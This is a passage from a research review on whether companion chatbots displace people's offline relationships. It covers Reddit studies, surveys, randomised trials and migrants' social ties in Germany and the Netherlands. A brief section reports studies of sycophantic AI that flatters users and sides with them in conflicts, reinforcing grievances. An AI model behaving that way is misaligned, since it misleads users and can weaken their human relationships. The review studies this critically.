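|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini forums | 5,849 | +0.58 | +1.28 | +1.39 |
| Users of Alexa and Google Assistant forums | 5,657 | +0.58 | +1.83 | +0.95 |
| Users of forums about films and cute animals | 6,770 | +0.44 | +1.67 | +0.61 |

The paper also gives the loneliness results as relative effects of 63% to 106%, which sound much larger than the absolute effects because few posts express loneliness. If the share of such posts rose from 0.5% to 1%, it would double but rise by only half a percentage point.

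The comparison with users of ordinary chatbots is particularly useful because both groups were interested enough in AI to post about it. But the starting date is each user's first post, not the day they began using Replika. Someone might use it happily for a year and join the forum only when something goes wrong. Yuan and colleagues mention the widespread distress after Replika abruptly removed its erotic role-play feature. Users who first posted about that would look as if the app had upset them from the start.

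Someone who joins a forum about companionship will probably write more about loneliness there, even if nothing else in their life has changed. If the outcome measure includes those posts, part of the rise comes from people discussing a new topic.

Matching may have widened the gap between the Replika users and the comparison groups. The paper's within-group figures show that loneliness language hardly rose among the Replika users but fell considerably in all three comparison groups. This resembles HomeNet, where heavier users did worse than lighter ones although the average participant did not become lonelier.

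Regression to the mean may explain the fall. Suppose Replika users normally write ten posts expressing loneliness per thousand and other Reddit users write five. A comparison user who also wrote ten has probably had an unusually bad year and will tend to write fewer in the next, whatever Replika does to its users. The researchers checked that the groups had followed similar trends before the starting date, but that check may not catch this problem.

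The study did not measure offline contact either. Yuan and colleagues interpret a narrower range of topics as "reduced outreach toward human ties", but what people discuss on Reddit is a poor indicator of whom they meet offline. The narrowing also appeared only in comparison with the two groups that posted about AI. Compared with people on the film and animal forums, Replika users' range of topics grew slightly.

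### What do surveys at a single moment add?

Before their follow-up, largely the same team had published *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*), a one-time survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. They scored about half a point lower on a seven-point well-being scale than other users, after the researchers accounted for intensity of use and background.

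Each standard deviation increase in the intensity of use in general went with 0.27 points higher well-being. In the later follow-up, the coefficient for intensity was slightly negative after the researchers controlled for earlier well-being. The comparison is rough because different people answered the second survey, but it suggests that happier people may already have been using chatbots more intensively. A one-time survey cannot distinguish that from a benefit of use.

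The survey also asked how many relatives and friends people felt able to talk to about private matters. This counts close ties whether or not people meet in person. It would include a migrant's sister abroad, and it would not change if someone stopped seeing a friend but still confided in her by phone.

People with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. An increase of one standard deviation in network size was associated with a drop of about three percentage points in that likelihood. The researchers treat network size as the cause, in line with social compensation, but a one-time survey would show the same pattern if companions had shrunk people's networks.

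There was no clear sign that companionship use was better or worse for people with small networks. For intensity the results did differ, and they are easy to misread. The model amounts to

association of intensity with well-being = .25 − .11 × network size

with network size in standard deviations from the average. For someone with a small network (one standard deviation below average), the association is .36, and for someone with a large network it is .14. Zhang and colleagues describe this as intensive use weakening the benefit of offline networks. It is equally true that intensive use had a stronger positive association with well-being among people with few close ties, which is what social compensation predicts. Stanford HAI's summary, which links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being, gives nearly the opposite impression.

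*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness. Participants had used chatbots at least weekly for a month or more, according to *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), an earlier version of the work. The 2025 model accounts for about half of the variation in loneliness, with factors including neuroticism, social network size and problematic use.

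The result is weaker evidence that companion use is harmless than it appears. If heavy use leads to problematic use, and problematic use makes people lonely, then a model that controls for problematic use will leave out that part of the effect. Liu and colleagues also identified seven types of user, some of whom gained social confidence while others risked further isolation, so an average effect near zero could combine benefits for some users with harm to others. The researchers measured network size and loneliness, but not changes in offline contact.

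Some surveys find companion users worse off, but *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't. The difference was larger among those with weaker human connections. Among users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. Differences in who chooses to use a companion could bias such comparisons in either direction, since lonely young Americans may seek out Character.AI, while the older people in Guangzhou who try a chatbot may be the more active ones.

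### Crowding out or selection?

Most of these results could be explained either by companions crowding out human relationships or by differences in who chooses to use companions.

| Result | Crowding-out reading | Selection reading |
|---|---|---|
| Social chatbot use predicts feeling more isolated four months later | Chatting replaces more rewarding conversations | One question misses some of the isolation that led people to chat |
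| More engaged Character.AI users spend less time with others | Chatting takes the place of meeting people | People with empty evenings have more time to chat |
| Replika users' language becomes lonelier than that of matched users | Users withdraw from friends | People join the forum when their lives are getting worse |
| Users with few close ties more often want companionship | Companions weaken close ties | Lack of close ties leads people to companions |

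There is good evidence of selection. Folk and Dunn found it with both of their measures, and events occurred in the order that selection would require. Many of the companion users whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed had also started during a difficult time. One interviewee said the chatbot had advised seeking out more people, "but then there was no one with me".

The evidence for crowding out is thinner. Folk and Dunn's result for emotional isolation also has the right order in time, but it concerns a feeling rather than actual contact with people. The most direct support comes from the interviews. One woman said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me", and added that she no longer saw the need for a circle of friends. She had tried to put human connection first but usually ended up in bed chatting with Replika. Another user's family and friends complained about how much he talked to chatbots.

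These accounts describe changes within one person's life, which the statistical studies mostly can't. But Yuan and colleagues recruited interviewees from online communities for companion users, so the accounts are weak evidence of how common such changes are. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit community about AI partners, 1.1% explicitly described replacing human relationships with AI. That is probably an underestimate, since people may not notice a friendship fading or may choose not to post about it.

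The two readings differ on when contact should fall. If companions displace friends, time with friends should start to drop after use increases. If selection explains the association, contact should be low or falling before then. Checking this requires at least two, and preferably several, measurements of contact before people start using a companion. Neither the four-wave survey nor the Character.AI follow-up has them.

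Both processes could also operate together. The Stanford researchers warn of a vicious circle in which people with few ties turn to companions, see others less and become lonelier still. The strength of this circle would depend on the size of each effect. Suppose a one standard deviation increase in loneliness raised chatbot use by .10 standard deviations, and a one standard deviation increase in use raised loneliness by .10. After one full cycle, an initial increase of one standard deviation in loneliness would add only another .01 standard deviations. If both effects were .50, it would add .25.

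## What do randomised trials of chatbot use show?

Randomised trials show that talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while, but there is little sign that the benefit lasts. Two trials compared more AI use with less and measured contact with other people. In both, the group that used AI less had more contact.

Random assignment avoids the selection problem that affects the year-long panels. But no trial assigned chatbot use for longer than five weeks, and in most trials participants chatted because researchers had asked them to.

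### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested short chatbot conversations in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people who chatted for 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic bot felt significantly less lonely afterwards, and talking to another person helped about as much. A bot that was helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness slightly, and one prompted to be useless did not reduce it. The relief therefore seems to depend on how the bot responds, not just on having something to do. In a further study, people who had such a conversation every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

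The researchers claim only that companions reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness", at least over a day and a week, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Companions could do this and still displace offline ties. Suppose that in January Tomasz scores 50 on a 100-point loneliness scale, and that a chat each evening lowers his score by 10 points until he goes to bed. Because he feels better, he stops ringing his friends, and by June his usual score has risen to 65. Each chat still lowers it by 10 points, so researchers who questioned him before and after each one would always find relief. Yet he is lonelier after chatting in June (55) than he was before chatting in January (50).

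### Two to five weeks with a chatbot

In the longer trials, much depends on what the researchers compared the chatbot with. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The games were a good comparison because both groups spent the time typing alone on a phone or computer. Time-stamped screenshots from participants showed that both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week.

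Among the 155 people who finished the trial, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The social health scale mostly measures how satisfied people are with their friends, family and community. Neither scale measures how often people see each other, so the trial provides little evidence about whether Replika displaced meetings with other people.

The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. On a five-point scale, Replika users averaged 1.95 after a week and players 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks, but there was no significant difference by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. But participants were asked whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so Replika users could have been thinking of Replika when they answered.

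Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly positive. I would not put much weight on this, since the researchers did not randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed, and seeing it as humanlike was unrelated to scores on the social health scale. The same correlation also appeared, more weakly, among the people playing word games, some of whom attributed mental states to the games.

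Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues (2025), who encouraged 89 people to have a social or emotional conversation with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. They also said they liked spending time with other people, and this liking grew during the trial, but that does not show that they spent more time with others.

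#### A chatbot or a classmate

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry, every day for two weeks (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only the students who texted another person were less lonely afterwards. Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than writing the journal entry did.

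However, Metko notes in a summary of the study that the paired students met in person at the start, so they could hope to sit together in lectures or go for lunch. The trial therefore shows that contact with a possible friend did more to reduce loneliness than contact with a chatbot, but it does not show that identical messages would work better if a human had typed them.

The result matters for displacement if people chat with AI when they would otherwise have messaged a classmate. If they would otherwise have watched a video, the journal is probably the fairer comparison, and the chatbot neither helped nor harmed relative to it.

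#### A trial in which everyone had a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a larger trial, with 981 people over four weeks. All of them were to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomised two things:

- **Format:** text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice.
- **Topic:** personal, non-personal or left open.

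The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one causes harm, although people sometimes cite the result as evidence that chatbots are harmless.

According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

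The best-known finding from this trial is that people who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The coefficients were small, at about .03 to .06. More importantly, the researchers assigned participants to type or speak, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so this result is as open to selection as the panel results were.

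### Did people see less of each other?

The most direct test of displacement so far comes from France. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The sample was 12,365 adults, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

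The group that researchers asked to chat became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that the chat group spent less time in person with friends and family.

The design has two strengths. First, the researchers registered a plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), before the trial began. It predicted that people might eat fewer meals alone and meet friends more if AI conversations helped them cope, and that the reverse should happen if the conversations replaced human company. Second, the researchers asked about countable events from the past seven days, such as dinners alone and meetings with friends or relatives from outside the household, which most people can remember better than they can judge how sociable they have been.

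The control group had no comparable task, which is a weakness. The researchers asked the chatbot group to talk daily about their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns, and four weeks of dwelling on concerns might lower anyone's mood, with or without AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave someone less inclined to go out. That would still be displacement, but a third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would have shown how much of the effect came from the AI rather than the subject matter.

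The size of the effects also matters, but the abstract gives only their direction. A trial this large can detect very small effects, and the researchers planned for it to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. If the number of dinners people eat alone has a standard deviation of 2.5 a week, that difference would be 0.15 dinners a week, or one more dinner alone every six or seven weeks.

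Participants rated their AI conversations as pleasant, even though they ended the month lonelier than the control group. Osmonbekov writes that people thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human, but the plan includes only a rating of how pleasant the AI conversations were, with no human conversation for comparison. The trial's results are compatible with De Freitas and colleagues' because people can enjoy each conversation and feel better after it, yet still end the month slightly lonelier than they otherwise would have.

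#### Taking AI away

In a trial published in November 2026, Zhao and colleagues studied the effects of giving up AI rather than using it. The table gives the main differences between the two-week and one-day groups, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of giving up AI for two weeks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | .028 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | .019 |
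| Social support | +0.10 | .015 |
| Number of daily interactions (daily questionnaires) | +0.15 | .007 |
| Time spent socialising (daily questionnaires) | +0.13 | .077 |
| Time spent working (daily questionnaires) | −0.05 | .576 |

These effects are small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.10 means a random member of the two-week group would be less lonely than a random member of the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The margins of error are also wide. The p-values imply that the true effect on loneliness could be anywhere from about −0.01 to −0.19, and the effect on in-person interaction from about 0.03 to 0.34.

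When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% described little or no change and 8.8% described worse or mixed interactions.

The trial has several other weaknesses:

- **Dropout:** 86% of the two-week group completed the final questionnaire but only 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the former stood to earn $80 for staying off AI and the latter less than $6. If contented people in the one-day group were the likeliest to leave, those who remained would have made giving up AI look better than it was. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar estimates.
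- **Expectations:** Participants knew what they had given up, and some may have expected to see more of their friends. Having the other group give up AI for a day should have reduced this problem but could not remove it.
- **Compliance:** The researchers blocked 36 AI web addresses in participants' Chrome browsers and could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device. They relied on participants to admit to using other chatbots on their phones. By these measures, 81% of the two-week group's finishers complied fully.

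The French trial shares some of these weaknesses, since its participants also knew their group and reported their own outcomes. Still, contact fell when people added AI conversations and rose when they gave up AI, which is consistent with displacement. The two results agree only loosely, though, because the French participants were adding personal conversations and most of the Americans were giving up help with tasks.

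### Flattery and relationship-seeking

Chatbots might weaken ties before they reduce contact, by changing how people feel about dealing with each other. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Their work includes a three-week study of how people approach close relationships, and the paper's title gives the main result: *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*. This is better evidence than Reddit posts that companion AI makes human relationships seem more demanding, but people who find a friendship harder work may not see that friend less.

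In their plan, Fréget and colleagues raised the related possibility that an AI may side with people who describe a conflict to it, and so reinforce their grievance. For example, a woman who has argued with her flatmate about the washing-up might apologise that evening if she thinks it over alone, but not if a chatbot has told her she was right.

Kirk and colleagues (2025) used steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, to vary by degrees how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user. Their title, *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, indicates that the effects varied with dose and exposure. If so, two trials could disagree simply because one used a more relationship-seeking chatbot or had people use it for longer.

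Zhao and colleagues cite both papers as finding limited evidence of changes in psychological well-being over a few weeks, and they also found no significant change in broader well-being. Researchers who measure only well-being could therefore miss early changes in people's relationships.

### Assigned use and chosen use

Most people in these trials would probably not have chosen to use a companion chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed participants four weeks after their trial ended. Among those who answered, 62% of the word-game players had kept playing after the trial, but only 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. At the time of the survey, 6 of the 65 Replika users who answered were still using it.

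This makes it easy to miss harm to the people who would use a companion by choice. Suppose that 9% of participants are the kind of people who would keep using Replika (roughly 6 in 65), that it reduces their contact with others by half a standard deviation, and that it has no effect on anybody else. The average effect would be

0.09 × 0.5 + 0.91 × 0 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

which is far too small for a trial of 155 people to detect.

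Assigned use also differs from voluntary use in timing and amount. Someone who chooses to chat may do so for two hours on a Friday night when she might otherwise have gone out, while a study participant assigned ten minutes a day can chat on the bus instead of listening to a podcast.

On the other hand, assigned use could be more harmful than chosen use. People who find that a chatbot makes them feel worse can normally stop using it, but the French researchers asked participants to continue for 28 days. The French trial also used an encouragement design, so its averages include people who ignored the request to chat.

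Zhao and colleagues avoided much of this problem by recruiting people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. But they accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Somebody who considers a chatbot her closest friend might well refuse, so the results are probably least informative about the most attached users.

### What could a month-long trial miss?

A null result after three or four weeks rules out large, fast effects, but not small or slow ones. In a simple trial with *n* people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

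2.8 × √(2 / *n*)

standard deviations. The table applies this formula to four of the trials, assuming equal groups where the exact split is unclear. Adjusting for people's earlier scores would make the trials somewhat more sensitive.

| Trial | People in each group compared | Minimum chatting | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | About 78 (Replika or word games) | 3.5 hours over three weeks | 0.45 |
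| Li and colleagues | About 99 (chatbot or journal) | Daily messages for two weeks | 0.40 |
| Fang and colleagues | About 327 (any two formats) | 2 hours 20 minutes over four weeks | 0.22 |
| Fréget and colleagues | About 4,000 (planned) | 28 conversations over four weeks | 0.06 |

If using a companion for a year reduced contact by 0.30 standard deviations, and the effect built up evenly, the reduction after three weeks would be only about 0.02 standard deviations. Guingrich and Graziano would have needed more than 100,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

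The effect may build up unevenly. A colleague will probably invite someone again after two refusals, but may give up after the sixth. A one-month trial would record no lost friends. Friendships that never form would take even longer to detect, because researchers would have to wait for the control group to make theirs.

Short trials can also exaggerate long-term harm. HomeNet's early effects mostly faded, and the extra dinners alone in France might too, as people get bored with the chatbot or learn when it helps. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the gap in time spent socialising grew by 0.024 standard deviations a day. At that rate it would reach almost nine standard deviations in a year. That is implausibly large, so the growth must level off, but a two-week trial can't show when.

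One hint that effects accumulate is that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, though their usual daily minutes of use made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more of their day. If so, trials that introduce people to a chatbot would underestimate the effects on established users. But the researchers did not randomise when people opened their accounts, and early users may differ from later ones in ways that also affect how they respond to giving up AI.

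## Why is displacement harder to detect among migrants?

Displacement is harder to detect among migrants because moving to another country changes people's ties, loneliness and use of technology at about the same time. Someone who has just arrived needs her phone to reach old friends and may use a chatbot to translate a rental contract. Over the next few years she may learn the language and find work, and her family may join her. Each of these changes could affect both how many people she sees and how much she talks to a chatbot.

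A migrant's ties may change in different directions. She might see less of the compatriots who helped her settle in, get to know her neighbours, and call her sister more often. A simple count of her contacts could stay the same throughout.

### How lonely are migrants?

Much of the best recent evidence comes from Germany. *Social isolation and loneliness among refugees in Germany* (2024), a report by the country's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), found that around a fifth of refugees said in 2021 that they often or very often felt lonely, compared with about 6% of people without a migration background.

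The difference in close relationships was much smaller. About 14% of refugees had none, compared with 10% to 11% of other immigrants and of people without a migration background. Since more refugees feel lonely than lack a close relationship, at least some lonely refugees have someone to confide in. They may lack casual company, or their confidant may live far away.

Refugee men more often have no close relationships, while refugee women have few outside the family. During their first six years in Germany, 15% of the women had contact with non-relatives less than once a month, compared with about 5% of the men (Eckhard and Siegert, 2025, *Social isolation among refugees in Germany*).

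Displacement is difficult to detect in the migrants who might be most at risk, because someone already in the lowest category of contact can't report a decrease. If a chatbot keeps a woman in that category from getting to know a neighbour, her answers will be the same before and after she starts using it.

Refugees are lonelier than other migrants, on average. *Perceived loneliness* (Rüdel and Joly, 2024) compared recent arrivals in Germany from four countries and found that Syrian refugees were lonelier than Poles, Italians and Turks. Syrians more often had no local German contacts, had lived through traumatic events, and had moved for their physical safety, and these differences accounted for most of the gap in loneliness. In all four groups, people who experienced discrimination or were outside the labour force were lonelier.

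This was a one-time survey, so the lack of German contacts could be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. But trauma before the move can't be a result of anything that happened in Germany, and it could affect both how many people a refugee meets and whether she prefers talking to a chatbot. The chatbot would then look like the cause of her isolation.

The difference in loneliness between long-settled immigrants and non-immigrants is small. *Loneliness as a pathway to immigrant health decline* (Shi and Loi, 2025) reports a standardised coefficient of .039 for being an immigrant, based on 7,243 people in Germany's main household panel, about 9% of whom were immigrants. If both variables are standardised, immigrants and non-immigrants differ by about 0.14 standard deviations in loneliness (.039 divided by .28, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable when 9% of people are a "yes").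 The association was significant for women but not for men.

However, 92% of these immigrants had lived in Germany for more than ten years, and the sample included only 27 men who had been there for less, so the result provides little evidence about newcomers. Differences between migrants and non-migrants also depend on the outcome measured. *Psychological distress, loneliness, and satisfaction with life during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Benavente, Fadnes and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in life satisfaction between migrants and non-migrants in Norway.

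### What changes after arrival?

Most of the lonely first-year students Peplau described were no longer lonely by spring. Migrants don't seem to recover as quickly or as reliably. Kriechel, Milewski and Bujard (2025), in *The Affective Well-Being of Ukrainian Refugees in Germany*, followed refugees from summer 2022 to autumn 2024 and found that their moods improved, mostly because they felt negative emotions less often. But the scale covers anger, worry, happiness and sadness, and someone can worry less and still be lonely.

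*The ties that bind and break*, by van der Linden, Politi and Dangubić, is about 647 Syrian refugees in Rotterdam who answered questionnaires in 2019 and again in 2020–21. They had been in the Netherlands for about four years on average. Their average loneliness barely changed, from 2.53 to 2.54 on a six-point scale, but the second questionnaire came during the pandemic, which may have cancelled out an improvement.

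Migrants can also appear to recover because the unhappiest among them leave. Shi and Loi discuss this problem in relation to health, where older immigrants in poor health tend to return to their countries of origin. If lonely newcomers also go home, the average loneliness of those who remain will fall each year even if nobody has made a friend.

#### Language, work, legal status and family

Several changes that help migrants make friends could also change their use of companion AI. Eckhard and Siegert found that refugees with better German were less isolated on every measure in the study, and that those with jobs were more likely to have contact with non-relatives and with Germans. Refugees in mass accommodation were less likely to have any contact with Germans. *Loneliness among refugees in Germany* links loneliness to fleeing alone, living in shared accommodation, feeling unwelcome and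 not taking part in language or counselling courses.

The table shows how such changes could mislead researchers. The effects on contact have some support in these studies, but the effects on companion use are guesses.

| Change in a migrant's life | Likely effect on contact | Possible effect on companion use | What researchers might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the language | Sees more local people | Falls, because talking to people gets easier | Using the companion less led to more contact |
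| Loses a job | Sees fewer people | Rises, because there is more free time | The companion displaced colleagues |
| Partner arrives from abroad | Has less time for people outside the family | Falls, because there is company at home | The companion had been helping to maintain friendships |

Language learning alone could make a chatbot appear to displace offline ties when it does not. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anybody's contacts, and 200 newcomers each start out seeing five people a week and chatting with it for five hours. A year later, half of them speak the language well, see eight people a week and use the chatbot for two hours. The other half still struggle with the language, see four people a week and use the chatbot for six hours. The heavier users now see half as many people as the lighter users. Controlling for how many people each newcomer saw at the start would not help,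 because everyone started with five.

The arrival of a partner could hide displacement. Roth argues in *The influence of family involvement on the social contacts of refugees* that keeping up family relationships takes time that refugees could otherwise spend building relationships outside the family. So a man whose wife joins him may give up both his companion app and his weekly football with friends. His app use and his contact with friends would then fall together, whereas displacement predicts that contact falls as use rises. Enough such cases could mask a real loss of contact among other users.

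Family separation is common among Ukrainian refugees, many of whom are women whose partners stayed behind. *Loneliness as a mediator between family separation and life satisfaction* (Levchuk, Jasilionis and colleagues, 2026) found that separation was associated with life satisfaction entirely through loneliness and barriers to integration. The data again come from a single point in time, but the finding suggests that reunification could sharply reduce the loneliness that draws someone to a companion AI.

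#### Refugees, workers and students

These changes affect groups of migrants differently, so an average across all migrants could be hard to interpret. Refugees often can't choose when the changes happen. Rüdel and Joly describe how Germany's asylum system limits where Syrians can live, separates families, delays entry into work and leaves people unsure whether they can stay. A refugee who moves from a hostel to her own flat may gain new neighbours in the same week that she stops living near compatriots.

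Work is likely to be labour migrants' main source of local contacts, at least at first. Those who lose a job can therefore lose colleagues as well as income, and in some countries the right to stay.

International students usually arrive alongside other newcomers, and their timetable brings them together. But Xu, Blijenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Transitions*, note that academic pressure often leads them to put studying ahead of socialising. Exams could reduce a student's time with friends while increasing her use of ChatGPT for coursework. If researchers counted every hour on ChatGPT as companion use, these effects of exams would look like displacement.

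### Three kinds of tie

Migrants' ties need to be split into at least three kinds:

- **Local ties with compatriots**, such as a Syrian neighbour in Rotterdam.
- **Local ties with others**, such as a Dutch colleague or a neighbour from a third country.
- **Ties abroad**, such as a sister in Damascus whom the migrant now reaches by phone.

Moving turns many offline ties into ties abroad. A woman who had lunch with her sister every Sunday now calls her instead. A yearly visit would technically make the sister an offline tie again. It is simpler to count ties abroad separately and record visits and calls for each.

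In the Rotterdam study, Van der Linden and colleagues asked separately how often people were in contact with Dutch friends, Dutch neighbours, Syrian friends and Syrian neighbours in the Netherlands, and with family and friends abroad. They used a statistical model to sort respondents into four profiles. Between 2019 and the pandemic, the share with frequent contact only with people abroad rose from 24% to 35%, while the share in each of the other profiles fell.

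The table gives average loneliness for the six commonest patterns, on a scale from 1 (never lonely) to 6 (lonely every day).

| Frequent contact in 2019 | Frequent contact in 2020–21 | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad and Dutch | Abroad only | 3.14 |
| Abroad only | Abroad only | 3.04 |
| Abroad, Syrian and Dutch | Abroad and Syrian | 2.63 |
| Abroad and Syrian | Abroad and Syrian | 2.57 |
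| Abroad and Syrian | Abroad only | 2.43 |
| Abroad, Syrian and Dutch | Abroad, Syrian and Dutch | 2.05 |

People who kept in contact with Dutch people, other Syrians and people abroad were the least lonely, and those who went from having Dutch contacts to having contact only with people abroad were the loneliest. People who lost frequent contact with other Syrians were no lonelier than those who kept it. A study that added up all local contacts would have treated losing Dutch contacts the same as losing Syrian ones.

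These differences may not be effects of losing contact. People who were already lonely may have been more likely to let Dutch friendships lapse, and the researchers compared average loneliness without adjusting for how lonely each group had been in 2019. Some groups are also small, with as few as 39 people.

I also doubt the conclusion that ties abroad served as a "social safety net". All four profiles had frequent contact abroad, so there was no group without it for comparison. On average, contact with family abroad stayed the same and contact with friends abroad fell, so people did not generally make up for lost local contact by calling abroad more. The researchers write that about half of the sample lost some of their ties, but 54% stayed in the same profile. The published proportions imply that about 30% lost a kind of frequent contact and 14% gained one.

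The questions are an incomplete measure of displacement because they don't distinguish a coffee with a Dutch friend from a WhatsApp message to her. They measure contact with local people, but not how much of it is offline. They also leave out friends in Rotterdam who are neither Dutch nor Syrian, such as an Eritrean whom a refugee met in a language class.

#### Which ties could a companion displace?

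A companion could affect each kind of tie differently. Suppose the six people Marta saw in a week in January were five compatriots and one local, and the four she saw in June were one compatriot and three locals. She saw fewer people overall but three times as many locals, perhaps because she practised the language with the app, or because she found a new job. If she also went from two calls home a week to five, her total contacts, counting those calls, rose from eight to nine.

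Hall and colleagues' principle of functional similarity suggests that calls home may be especially easy to displace. Like a call to a sister, a companion app offers conversation and comfort through a phone, and it's available when she is asleep in another time zone. A companion could therefore reduce calls home while leaving dinners with neighbours unchanged. By the definition used here, that would reduce contact without reducing offline ties.

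It is less clear whether fewer calls would be bad for a migrant. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which ties abroad comforted some refugees but made others lonelier if they had little support nearby. Rüdel and Joly cite a study of European migrants in which the depth of their contact with natives mattered more than its frequency, and the number of natives they knew made no difference. So a companion AI might do much more harm by displacing one close friendship than by displacing several shallow contacts.

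### What can existing panels show?

Several panels have followed migrants' ties, but the published results don't show whether using a technology changed those ties. The table lists the main panels.

| Panel | Who took part and when | What it recorded about ties |
|---|---|---|
| IAB-BAMF-SOEP | Refugees in Germany, every year since 2016 | Time with non-relatives and Germans every year from 2016 to 2022; close relationships from 2017 to 2019; number of close friends in 2022 |
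| BiB/FReDA | Ukrainian refugees in Germany, since 2022 | Contact with Germans, among other topics |
| Rotterdam panel | Refugees who received asylum status in 2016 | Contact with Dutch people, compatriots and people abroad |
| LISS immigrant panel | Immigrants in the Netherlands, 2010 to 2014 | Contacts with family, friends, neighbours and acquaintances in August 2011 |

The Dutch LISS panel is relevant to the internet's effects on migrants' ties because it covered social integration and leisure as well as work, health and family (Women on the Move, *Longitudinal Internet studies for the Social Sciences*). But the detailed questionnaire on contacts described in *Social Contacts* (van der Houwen, 2012) ran only once, so by itself it can't show whether anybody's contacts changed. The panel also ended years before companion AI became common.

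The German refugee panel is more promising because it asked about contact every year. If researchers knew when each refugee had started using a chatbot for company, they could check whether contact was already falling, which neither the four-wave survey nor the Character.AI follow-up could do. DIW Berlin's *IAB-BAMF-SOEP Survey of Refugees* also lists contact with people of refugees' own ethnic background among its topics, so researchers could distinguish some kinds of tie. Annual questionnaires would still miss short spells of use.

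The panel of Ukrainian refugees started within months of the 2022 invasion, so it recorded their early lives in Germany. A study that recruited established migrants today would have to rely on their memories of that period. BiB, Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research, describes following refugees over three years as novel. ChatGPT came out a few months after the first questionnaire, so the first answers may provide a rare baseline from before these refugees used a chatbot. But later changes will be hard to attribute to chatbots, because many of the refugees were probably discovering them while also settling in.

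Drydakis's panel study, *Mobile applications aiming to facilitate immigrants' societal integration*, found that immigrants who used more apps designed to help them integrate were better integrated and had better general and mental health. These are associations, and someone who is already settling in well may have more reason to install an app for finding a job or a course. Integration is also broader than friendship, so a person could become better integrated by learning the language and finding work without seeing more people outside working hours.

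Researchers have disagreed about which ties social media strengthens. In *Interethnic Contact Online*, Dekker, Belabas and Scholten describe some studies in which it encouraged contact between ethnic groups and others in which it deepened ties within a group or with people abroad. They interviewed 52 young people whose parents had migrated to find out when each happens. The same platform could do both, so measuring only one kind of tie would be misleading.

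### How do migrants use chatbots?

Existing studies show why migrants use chatbots and what they think of them, but not whether migrants' contact with other people changed, so they do not measure displacement.

The most detailed interviews are in Khozaei, Carbon and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the Perceived Social Support (PSS) of ChatGPT among Female Migrants*. The researchers used LinkedIn to contact 300 educated women working in six Gulf countries, and 64 agreed to take part. All had migrated within the previous year. In autumn 2023, the participants spent two weeks using ChatGPT as much as possible for any kind of support, then gave interviews of 15 to 45 minutes.

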